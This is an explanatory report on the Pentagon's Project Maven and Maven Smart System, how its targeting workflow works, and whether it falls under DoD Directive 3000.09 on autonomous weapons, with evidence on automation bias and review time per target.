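# Project Maven and the line between decision support and autonomous weapons under DoD Directive 3000.09

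## What Project Maven does and how officials have described it

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme that applies machine learning to military intelligence and, increasingly, to targeting. It began in April 2017 as an attempt to spot objects in drone video. Its best-known product today is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that military staff use to view a battlefield, handle proposed targets and order strikes. Officials have maintained since the beginning that Maven helps people decide and does not decide for them. That description matters in practice because a separate Pentagon policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain weapons that can select and attack targets on their own.

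*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes Maven from the Maven Smart System, though news reports often treat them as one thing. Maven is the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in imagery, while the Maven Smart System is one platform that draws on those models and many other sources.

### The memo of April 2017

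The US military had more drone video than it could watch. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) puts the total footage from US drones in the Middle East at more than 4 million hours by 2019. On 26 April 2017, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which gave the new team the broad objective of turning the department's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed".

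The team's first task was much narrower. It was to field software that would "augment or automate" the processing, exploitation and dissemination of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. This is the military's term for watching footage, working out what it shows and getting the result to whoever needs it. The first algorithms would detect objects, classify them and raise alerts. The team would organise the labelling of training data, find computing power and fit the algorithms into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. If that went well, it would bring similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence. Work placed the team under the undersecretary of defense for intelligence, with a steering group that included the department's lawyers.

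Work did not mention weapons or target selection. But he wrote that the effort should "enhance military decision-making", and actionable intelligence is by definition intelligence that someone can act on, so the project was indirectly connected to the use of force from the start.

Early results were mixed. UAS Vision reported that in a Middle East trial with ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after a little more than a week of updates. Lawfare reported that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. The programme still grew. In its fiscal 2020 budget text, the Department of Defense described algorithms that detect, classify and track objects such as people, vehicles and weapons in video, and listed other data for Maven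 to exploit, including captured enemy material and publicly available information.

### How the Maven Smart System handles a target

Public knowledge of the current system comes largely from demonstrations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it on video in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him at length. CSIS combined such demonstrations with Palantir documents and press reports, which together allow a fairly complete reconstruction of the path from sensor to strike.

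Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents into one live picture, even though much of the data comes in incompatible formats. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 sources in 2024. People used to combine the data by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, estimated in 2026 that analysts had once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

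Computer-vision models then search the imagery for objects of military interest. When a model finds one, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. The model draws and labels its boxes before anyone has looked, and an analyst then reviews each label and confirms or rejects it.

In the next stage, called fusion, the platform puts the detected object on a map together with other intelligence, the positions of friendly forces and the civilian population. Users switch layers on and off and judge what they are looking at. This stage now also uses large language models, which generate and analyse text. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said they can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time and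 help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Anthropic's model Claude powered these functions in the war with Iran, during a contract dispute between the company and the Pentagon.

A user who wants to pursue a detection moves it into a targeting workflow, which Stanley demonstrated with "left click, right click, left click". This step amounts to target nomination, which means proposing an object or person as a target before anyone approves an attack. Either the model or the user could be said to have nominated the target, since the model found the candidate and the user's clicks made it a proposal.

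The platform then matches the target with a weapon. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other strike assets in the area. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and then selects one.

The strike is then approved and the order sent through the same interface. According to CSIS, the user can order the strike once an asset is selected, then watch its effects through the surveillance feeds. The published workflow does not describe the software ordering a strike by itself. CSIS does not specify which officer must approve the attack, or whether the order goes directly to a weapon or to a crew that could still question it. Both points affect how much human judgement remains after the user orders the strike.

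According to an assessment of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Decision support and the loop

Decision support systems such as this analyse data and offer findings or recommendations to a person who decides; they do not themselves apply force. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems into those that describe what the data contains, those that predict what may happen, and those that prescribe a course of action. Maven now both describes, as when it labels trucks in a video, and prescribes, as when it ranks the aircraft that could bomb them. The three researchers also warn against reading too much into the word "support", since it presupposes that the software strengthens the human role, and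 one would have to establish that case by case.

Officials more often speak of a loop, meaning the cycle from observing something to acting on it. With a human in the loop, the process stops until a person acts, as when a gunner must press a button before each shot at an incoming missile. With a human on the loop, the process continues by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when the gun fires unless the gunner cancels. With the human out of the loop, the process runs to its end and nobody is in a position to intervene, as when the crew switches the gun on and walks away.

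"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" mean little unless one specifies the action involved. In the Maven Smart System, a person is in the loop for the strike because the user has to order it. Human involvement in detection is looser, since the models label objects continuously and people check the labels afterwards. Pentagon usage has also shifted. An article on the site SDQuebec reports that "human on the loop" had become the department's standard term for human involvement with AI and weapons, partly because some domains, such as cyber operations, require reactions too fast for a person to authorise. Commanders have continued to use "in the loop" when speaking about Maven.

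### The official description from 2017 to 2026

Cukor gave the earliest version at a technology conference in the summer of 2017. The Department of Defense's news report *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* quotes him as saying that "AI will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon" (the brackets and ellipsis are the report's). This was a forecast about the technology and did not limit what the department might later choose to build. He said AI would complement the human operator. The immediate aim was to recognise 38 classes of objects, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. In the same talk he also said that people and computers together would improve the ability of "weapon systems to detect objects", a use closer to combat than easing analysts' workload.

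Google's involvement brought Maven to wide public attention. In March 2018 Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, revealed that the company was supplying the programme with programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software. According to a company spokesperson, the software picked out images for a person to check and was "for non-offensive uses only", a phrase that Google also gave to Fortune (2018). EFF, a digital rights group, doubted this. It argued that, if the public record was right, Google's systems would flag people or objects for review, and in some cases a missile strike would follow. The two descriptions are compatible, because Google was describing what its software did and EFF was describing how the military would use the output. This difference between a component and the process around it recurs throughout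 the later argument about Maven.

Tadjdeh reported in *Google Versus The Pentagon* that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 urging the company to stay out of war. Google decided not to renew the contract and adopted a set of AI principles, which according to VentureBeat included a ban on creating autonomous weaponry. Palantir took Google's place soon afterwards and has been Maven's main industrial partner since.

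Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven before moving to the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spent much of 2019 answering the protest. In March he complained of "grave misperceptions about what DOD is actually working on" (Route Fifty, *'Grave misperceptions' of DOD's AI work sidetracks key conversations*, 2019). That month he told a Senate subcommittee that Maven was a "pathfinder project" for applying AI to the material that surveillance aircraft collect (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, 2019). FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven* reports that in November, on stage with Google's Kent Walker, he said Maven had never been "a weapons project" and had simply put computer vision on drones to detect objects from above. He also conceded that both sides had been too secretive and so had lost control of the story. Walker said the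 withdrawal was a decision about "a discrete contract", not about military work in general.

Shanahan's denial covered only Maven. He was open about wanting to use the technology elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Moving to Battlefield as Ethics Weighed* quotes him as saying, "We will use artificial intelligence in our weapons systems."

By February 2024 officials could no longer call Maven non-offensive. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of Central Command, said that its algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. Her interview, in Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, was the strongest confirmation up to then that American forces had bombed targets identified with AI. Moore described a different limit. Maven helped find potential targets, she said, but did not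 verify them or deploy weapons against them, and "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end." She also said that Central Command had tried an AI recommendation engine in exercises in late 2023, and that it "frequently fell short" of people in proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. Two years later, however, Stanley was presenting the ranking of strike assets as a standard feature.

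In 2025 officials emphasised scale, and the Pentagon cited "growing demand" when it raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract that May. They returned to the human role during the war against Iran. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot, and when. On 16 April he told a Pentagon briefing that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Stanley, in his demonstration that spring, was instead proud that users could go from identifying a target to "actioning that target" on a single system. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers had concluded from the video that AI was running the war, which the official denied.

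Over nine years, every speaker has said that a person makes the decision, but the work leading up to it has changed considerably. Cukor's analyst received labelled video and had to work out what, if anything, to attack. Cooper's staff can receive a candidate target with a ranked list of ways to strike it, and by saying "final" he concedes that software now contributes to earlier choices. The assurance is equally true of both arrangements, so readers can learn little from it about how much the person still decides.

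### Present standing

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. This gives the system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg wrote that it would also "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. Palantir had announced in 2024 that Maven became a programme of record at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023. The 2026 order concerns the Smart System specifically and moves its management from that agency to Stanley's office.

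Feinberg's larger aim was to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said this could change Maven from a platform that shares information and proposes targets for human review into a command-and-control platform from which the military does its targeting. CSIS's description of users ordering strikes inside the interface suggests that this change is already well under way.

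The number of users has risen steeply. A May 2024 contract was to bring the system to thousands of people at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Its initial value was $480 million, and the ceiling has since risen to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command had the platform, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley said that same September that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

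The Marine Corps widened access to Maven again on 1 October 2026. Its earlier licence covered only specified commands, and only on the military's network for secret information. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the new licence lets all commands, including the reserves, open accounts on any network their personnel may use. In *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, Vincent (2026) cites a source who said this covers the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. Many of these users will have no role in strikes. Marines now file routine situation reports through a Maven application, on the same platform where others nominate targets.

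## What Directive 3000.09 defines and requires, and where Maven falls

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Pentagon policy, not a law, and was first issued in November 2012. The current definitions come from the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the 2023 revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again. The policy binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out.

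### The definitions

The directive's 2023 glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which people can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" but which can engage targets without anyone's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant, once activated, "to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

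Whether a weapon is autonomous under the directive depends on who picks the target. A weapon that flies, navigates and steers itself into a target is not autonomous if a person picked that target. An autonomous weapon also doesn't need AI. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. It circles over an area for up to nine hours until it detects signals that match its stored library of enemy radars, then attacks the source. Whoever launches it chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

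The directive's definitions depend on five terms, but its glossary explains only two of them. An "operator" is a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, jokes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that there is no need to worry about bots controlling bots. In practice, the definition means that target selection by software cannot make a weapon semi-autonomous.

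To "select" is to identify an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A specific group must be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class or type of target, such as one model of tank. An officer who sends a munition against a particular column of tanks has therefore selected the target, but if the officer sends it against any tank of a given model in a valley, the munition selects the target.

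The glossary defines neither "activated" nor "engage". For a missile, activation is presumably the launch, but it is hard to say when someone activates software that runs day and night. Engaging a target evidently means applying force to it, and the directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as explosives. The glossary refers readers to the department's general dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". Maven's classification depends mostly on this term, but the directive has no test of its own for how closely a computer must be tied to a launcher before it becomes part of the weapon.

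The two main definitions also overlap, because autonomous weapons are defined by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their makers and users intend them to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The review rules for such weapons depend on intention, so a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.

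### Human judgement and the loop

Developers must design every weapon covered by the directive so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Neither provision sets a minimum time for a decision or a minimum amount of information. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances. Human Rights Watch objects that the text doesn't specify what is appropriate or who decides.

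Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes human judgement as an informed human decision that comes before the use of force. His main example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but when too many missiles approach at once, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode. The judgement then lies in the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to switch modes, since nobody approves each burst of fire. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to an imagined air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision after launch and cannot be recalled. In his view, this involves enough human judgement because one person authorised the use of force and another launched the missile.

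So the directive does not require a human in the loop or ban any type of autonomous weapon. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it, which Horowitz says was intentional. Senior officers have nevertheless claimed that it contains such rules. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop", citing department policy. Allen says that Pelini was "simply wrong" and that the policy expressly exempts from senior review some of the uses of autonomy Pelini believed it forbade. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim to Pelini's about lethal attacks on people.

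The misreading has continued since the directive was updated. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement. The claim accurately describes how Phalanx is used only if switching the gun to automatic counts as being in the loop, and by that standard the Harpy has a human in the loop too. Horowitz complains that the error holds back weapons that the policy allows. The error also falsely reassures the public, because when commanders promise that people always make the final decision, they are describing current practice, which the directive does not require them to continue.

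### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. These officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a legal review and evidence of realistic testing. Research and prototyping before formal development do not require approval.

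Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some forms of electronic attack do.

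Weapons exempt from senior review still have to meet the rest of the directive, including its testing rules, and the department is supposed to document why each one is exempt. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz said that other policies already governed cyber systems.

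The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which Scharre describes as an escape clause from the whole process.

It is unclear whether any weapon has ever gone through the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet noted that either no programme had met the conditions or the department had granted waivers to those that did. Allen suggested in 2022 that the absence of applicants was perhaps the best proof of how demanding the review is. But there would also be no applicants if developers had kept their weapons within the exemptions.

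The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. Human Rights Watch reports that at a briefing on 30 January 2023 an official told campaigners he could not comment on individual weapons. Kahn (2023) saw no evidence by that March that any weapon had been through the process, according to *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. In July 2026 Just Security knew of no report that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no official statement ruling it out.

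### What changed in 2023

The update kept the core definition of an autonomous weapon, the standard of human judgement and the two rounds of approval. The department's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributes the revision to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. The Pentagon had split one of the reviewing offices in two. It had also adopted five AI Ethical Principles in 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the directive now applies them to AI in weapons. A new working group and a flow chart help developers find out whether they need a review and how to get one.

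Some smaller edits matter more to what the policy permits. A comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows the main ones.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or type |
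| Systems that are not weapon systems | No express exclusion | Expressly outside the directive |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt if they target equipment |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose contact | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver | Three officials request it together; legal review still required | Any one of four officials can request it; no exception for legal review |

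Another paragraph of the 2023 text still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of their weapons, so the change in the last row is less drastic than it looks.

Scharre considers the definition of a specific target group the most significant clarification because it settles how much freedom a semi-autonomous weapon can have. He also notes that testing, which in 2012 had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, now only has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could cover a robot dog that carries supplies and has its own autonomous cannon, as long as it fires at equipment, not people.

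Human Rights Watch judged the new version an inadequate response to the dangers. One of its objections concerns the definition of "unintended engagement", the failure that the policy is meant to minimise. The 2012 definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. The organisation fears that this leaves out civilians harmed by an attack on the right target. However, the 2023 definition also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which weakens the objection.

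Human Rights Watch's larger objection is that the directive bans nothing. The group wants prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Horowitz agrees that the directive contains no prohibition but thinks this is right.

### Applying the definitions to Maven

The simplest reason for excluding Maven from the directive is that it is not a weapon system. It displays data, proposes targets and passes on orders, but something else delivers the bomb. Michael Meier, a law-of-war adviser to the Army's top lawyer, concluded that the directive did not govern three systems the Army tested in 2020 because none of them was a weapon system. TITAN combined data from various sources, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. Together they did much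 of what the Maven Smart System now does on one screen. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, accepts this reading in *The End of the Loop* (2026) and regards the result as a regulatory gap.

Even if Maven did count as part of a weapon, the whole arrangement would arguably be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, because a person turns a detection into a target and orders the strike. Maven would still need realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, data sources that they can audit, and a legal review. If it is not part of a weapon, the directive requires none of this, although other Pentagon policies may.

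The directive's glossary lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform by itself, including identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and "prioritizing selected targets". Maven routinely does the first two. The third covers only ranking targets that an operator has already chosen. One could infer that the drafters saw finding and proposing targets as part of what a weapon does, and that software which does so belongs under the directive.

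The wording does not support that inference. The list describes weapon systems that use autonomy for these functions, but it does not make everything that performs them a weapon system. A standalone radar also identifies potential targets without being a weapon system. The result is awkward, because an algorithm that cues targets inside a missile battery has to meet the directive's testing and design rules, while the same algorithm on a server that feeds the battery may not have to.

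The boundary of a weapon system is also less clear than the hilltop radar suggests. Scharre gives the Navy's Aegis as an example of a weapon system, and Aegis includes radars and computers as well as missile launchers. The 2023 text also provides for "networked defense," in which the weapon and the base it protects are in different places. Unlike Aegis, Maven serves many weapons and is not built around any one of them, but this difference matters less the more directly Maven's orders reach a launcher. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that treating such a chain of software as a weapon system would require a new definition, which implies that the current one does not cover it.

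The new definition of target selection also slightly weakens the fallback argument. The 2012 text defined selection as determining that the military would engage a target, which a human clearly does in Maven's workflow. The new text defines it as identifying a target for engagement, which is closer to what the software does when it proposes a candidate. On balance, the human still selects, because the glossary distinguishes cueing "potential targets" from the decision to select, which it leaves to the operator.

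Maven's growth does not bring it under the 2023 rules on modified weapons either. Human Rights Watch suggests that those rules could be a response to critics who complained that early armed drones had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The rules apply to changes in weapon systems, however, and Maven did not become a weapon system when it went from labelling video to ranking strike aircraft.

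### Four examples

When Maven flags a vehicle and an analyst rejects it, as happens in ordinary use, Directive 3000.09 does not require a review, because the software is not a weapon and no target has been engaged. This would be true even if the model were wrong a hundred times a day, because the directive sets no accuracy standard for software outside a weapon.

**An officer approves a target nomination and a crew carries out the strike.** This arrangement triggers no review either. It is roughly what Central Command described for its air strikes of February 2024. A bomb that steers itself to the chosen target is semi-autonomous, while the directive does not apply to a bomb that the crew guides by hand with a laser.

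**An officer approves a long list at once and munitions seek each target.** In this hypothetical case, the munitions are semi-autonomous and need no senior review if every entry is a particular vehicle and each munition may attack only the vehicle assigned to it. The list's length and whether the officer read it do not affect this classification. If the entries are types, such as any missile launcher of a certain model in the area, the munitions select the individual targets. They are then autonomous and need both approvals unless the deputy secretary waives them.

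Moving targets make this harder. Just Security raises the question of whether a swarm of drones sent against a formation of tanks may hunt for the individual tanks if the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The glossary allows munitions that lock on after launch, provided that tactics and procedures maximise the probability that the seeker finds only the selected targets when it switches on, but it does not specify how high that probability must be. The wider the area a munition has to search, the harder it is to argue that the officer selected what it hits.

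**An attack proceeds unless someone objects in time.** In this case, also hypothetical, Maven nominates a vehicle, a countdown starts, and a connected weapon fires at zero unless an officer cancels. The weapon is autonomous because it engages a target that no person has selected, and the officer's veto makes it operator-supervised. It needs senior review unless a defensive exemption applies, for instance because it is shooting down missiles aimed at a base. Calling Maven a support tool would not avoid this, since an operator has to be a person and the software's nomination does not count as a person's choice. The directive also forbids combatant commanders to use or modify weapons already in service in this way without specific approval. If an officer had already chosen the vehicle and the countdown only offered a last chance to cancel, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt, although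 the officer would see the same thing on the screen.

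## Whether AI-generated targeting leaves the human decision intact

In the Maven Smart System a person selects the target, so the system counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, if the directive applies at all. Critics argue that choosing from a list that software drew up is not really selecting, that approval at high speed can become a formality, and that the approval step would be easy to remove. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

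### Choosing from a list

Selecting a target requires singling it out from everything else that might be worth attacking. In Maven, software does much of this work. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. The user sees the targets the software has brought up. If singling out is the main part of selecting, a user who clicks on one only approves a selection that has already been made.

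The best reply is that commanders have never surveyed the whole battlefield themselves. Radar operators, drone crews and intelligence analysts have always determined what information reached them. An officer in 2003 who chose among targets that a cell of 2,000 people had prepared was also picking from a list, and nobody denied that the officer had selected the target. The software also does not change who is responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that under US targeting doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones.

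This reply refutes the claim that Maven's users select nothing, but software still differs from staff. An officer can ask an analyst why a building is on the list, how old the photograph is and what else the building could be. Software can provide this information only if its designers planned for such questions and its data is sound.

The other difference is in how easily a user can discover what the list leaves out. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a user follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a user fails to act because the system raised no alert. A user can reject a wrong proposal on the screen but will find it much harder to notice that a school has no blue no-strike box around it. Human staff also omit things, but an officer who relies on one platform for everything has fewer chances of hearing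 about an omission from someone else.

A person can be legally responsible for a strike without having known much about it when approving it. A Maven user still meaningfully selects targets if he or she can reject a target on the software's list for reasons that the list did not supply. That requires time, independent information and a willingness to disagree with the software.

### Approval in name only

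The second argument is that human approval is a safeguard only if the approver forms a view of the target, which takes time and attention. Maven raises the number of targets much faster than the Pentagon adds people to check them. People also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer could therefore approve every strike and exercise almost no judgement.

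Defenders reply that the software also saves time that staff can spend on judgment. If analysts once spent nearly all their time gathering data, as Cukor estimated, an officer with everything on one screen may judge better in five minutes than a predecessor did in an hour. Military users are also trained and may be less ready to trust the software than the theory assumes, a possibility that experiments have tested.

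Horowitz also studied automation bias with Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

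Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little, and 16 percent for those who knew most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in the technology. However, the differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Deference is also not limited to machines, since participants deferred most often to a human analyst with extensive training.

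Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They looked only at easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer, and in which the AI contradicted the participant's first choice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent, including rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex and knowledge of AI.

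Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, which is sensible. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 percent of rounds, and civilians in about 45 percent.

These results support the defenders' position, but the test was much less demanding than war. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven's analysts see the software's label first. They also did only ten rounds, not a week of long shifts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently very accurate, so a good system may cause complacency that a short experiment cannot show. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, and it tested cadets rather than experienced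 officers.

Small error rates also add up. If software proposed 5,000 targets a day, an illustrative 5 percent of them were wrong, and reviewers missed errors at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, about 20 mistaken targets would pass review every day.

In the best-known wartime cases of automation bias, Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system that tracks aircraft and identifies them as friend or foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The second cause is easy to miss if automation bias is treated as a weakness of individuals. A crew that trusts the machine because it is following procedure may show no personal bias, and better training of the crew would not fix the procedure.

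The USS Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is a counterexample. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Accuracy, staffing and minutes per target

Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, as Air Force Times noted after the war with Iran began. These figures are now dated, since they predate the language models that Central Command used in 2026, and they measure object recognition, not how often strikes hit the wrong target. They do show why human review mattered at the time, because analysts were clearly better than the software at identifying objects in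 images.

The process has since become much faster. Steckler (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official as saying that it could handle fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude had streamlined the work. Steckler also reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. That is about 342 a day, or 7 percent of the highest processing rate.

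The Pentagon has not said how many staff reviewed targets for Iran, so any estimate of how long people could look at each target depends on assumptions. The table uses two scenarios. In the first, 20 people each spend 12 hours a day reviewing targets. Twenty was the size of the 18th Airborne Corps cell in the exercises studied by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the second, every target must go through the one approving officer on duty, day or night.

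| Targets per day | Staff time per target, 20 people | Time per target, one approving officer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 processed | 144 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 processed | 14 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 processed | 2.9 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 342 struck | 42 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

If the officer has to consider everything the software can process, 17 seconds is barely enough to read an entry. If people discard most proposals early and the officer sees only those that US forces go on to strike, four minutes might be enough to assess a tank in open desert, but hardly enough for a building in a town. The 2003 cell of 2,000 people, working the same 12-hour shifts, would have had almost five hours of staff time for each of 5,000 targets.

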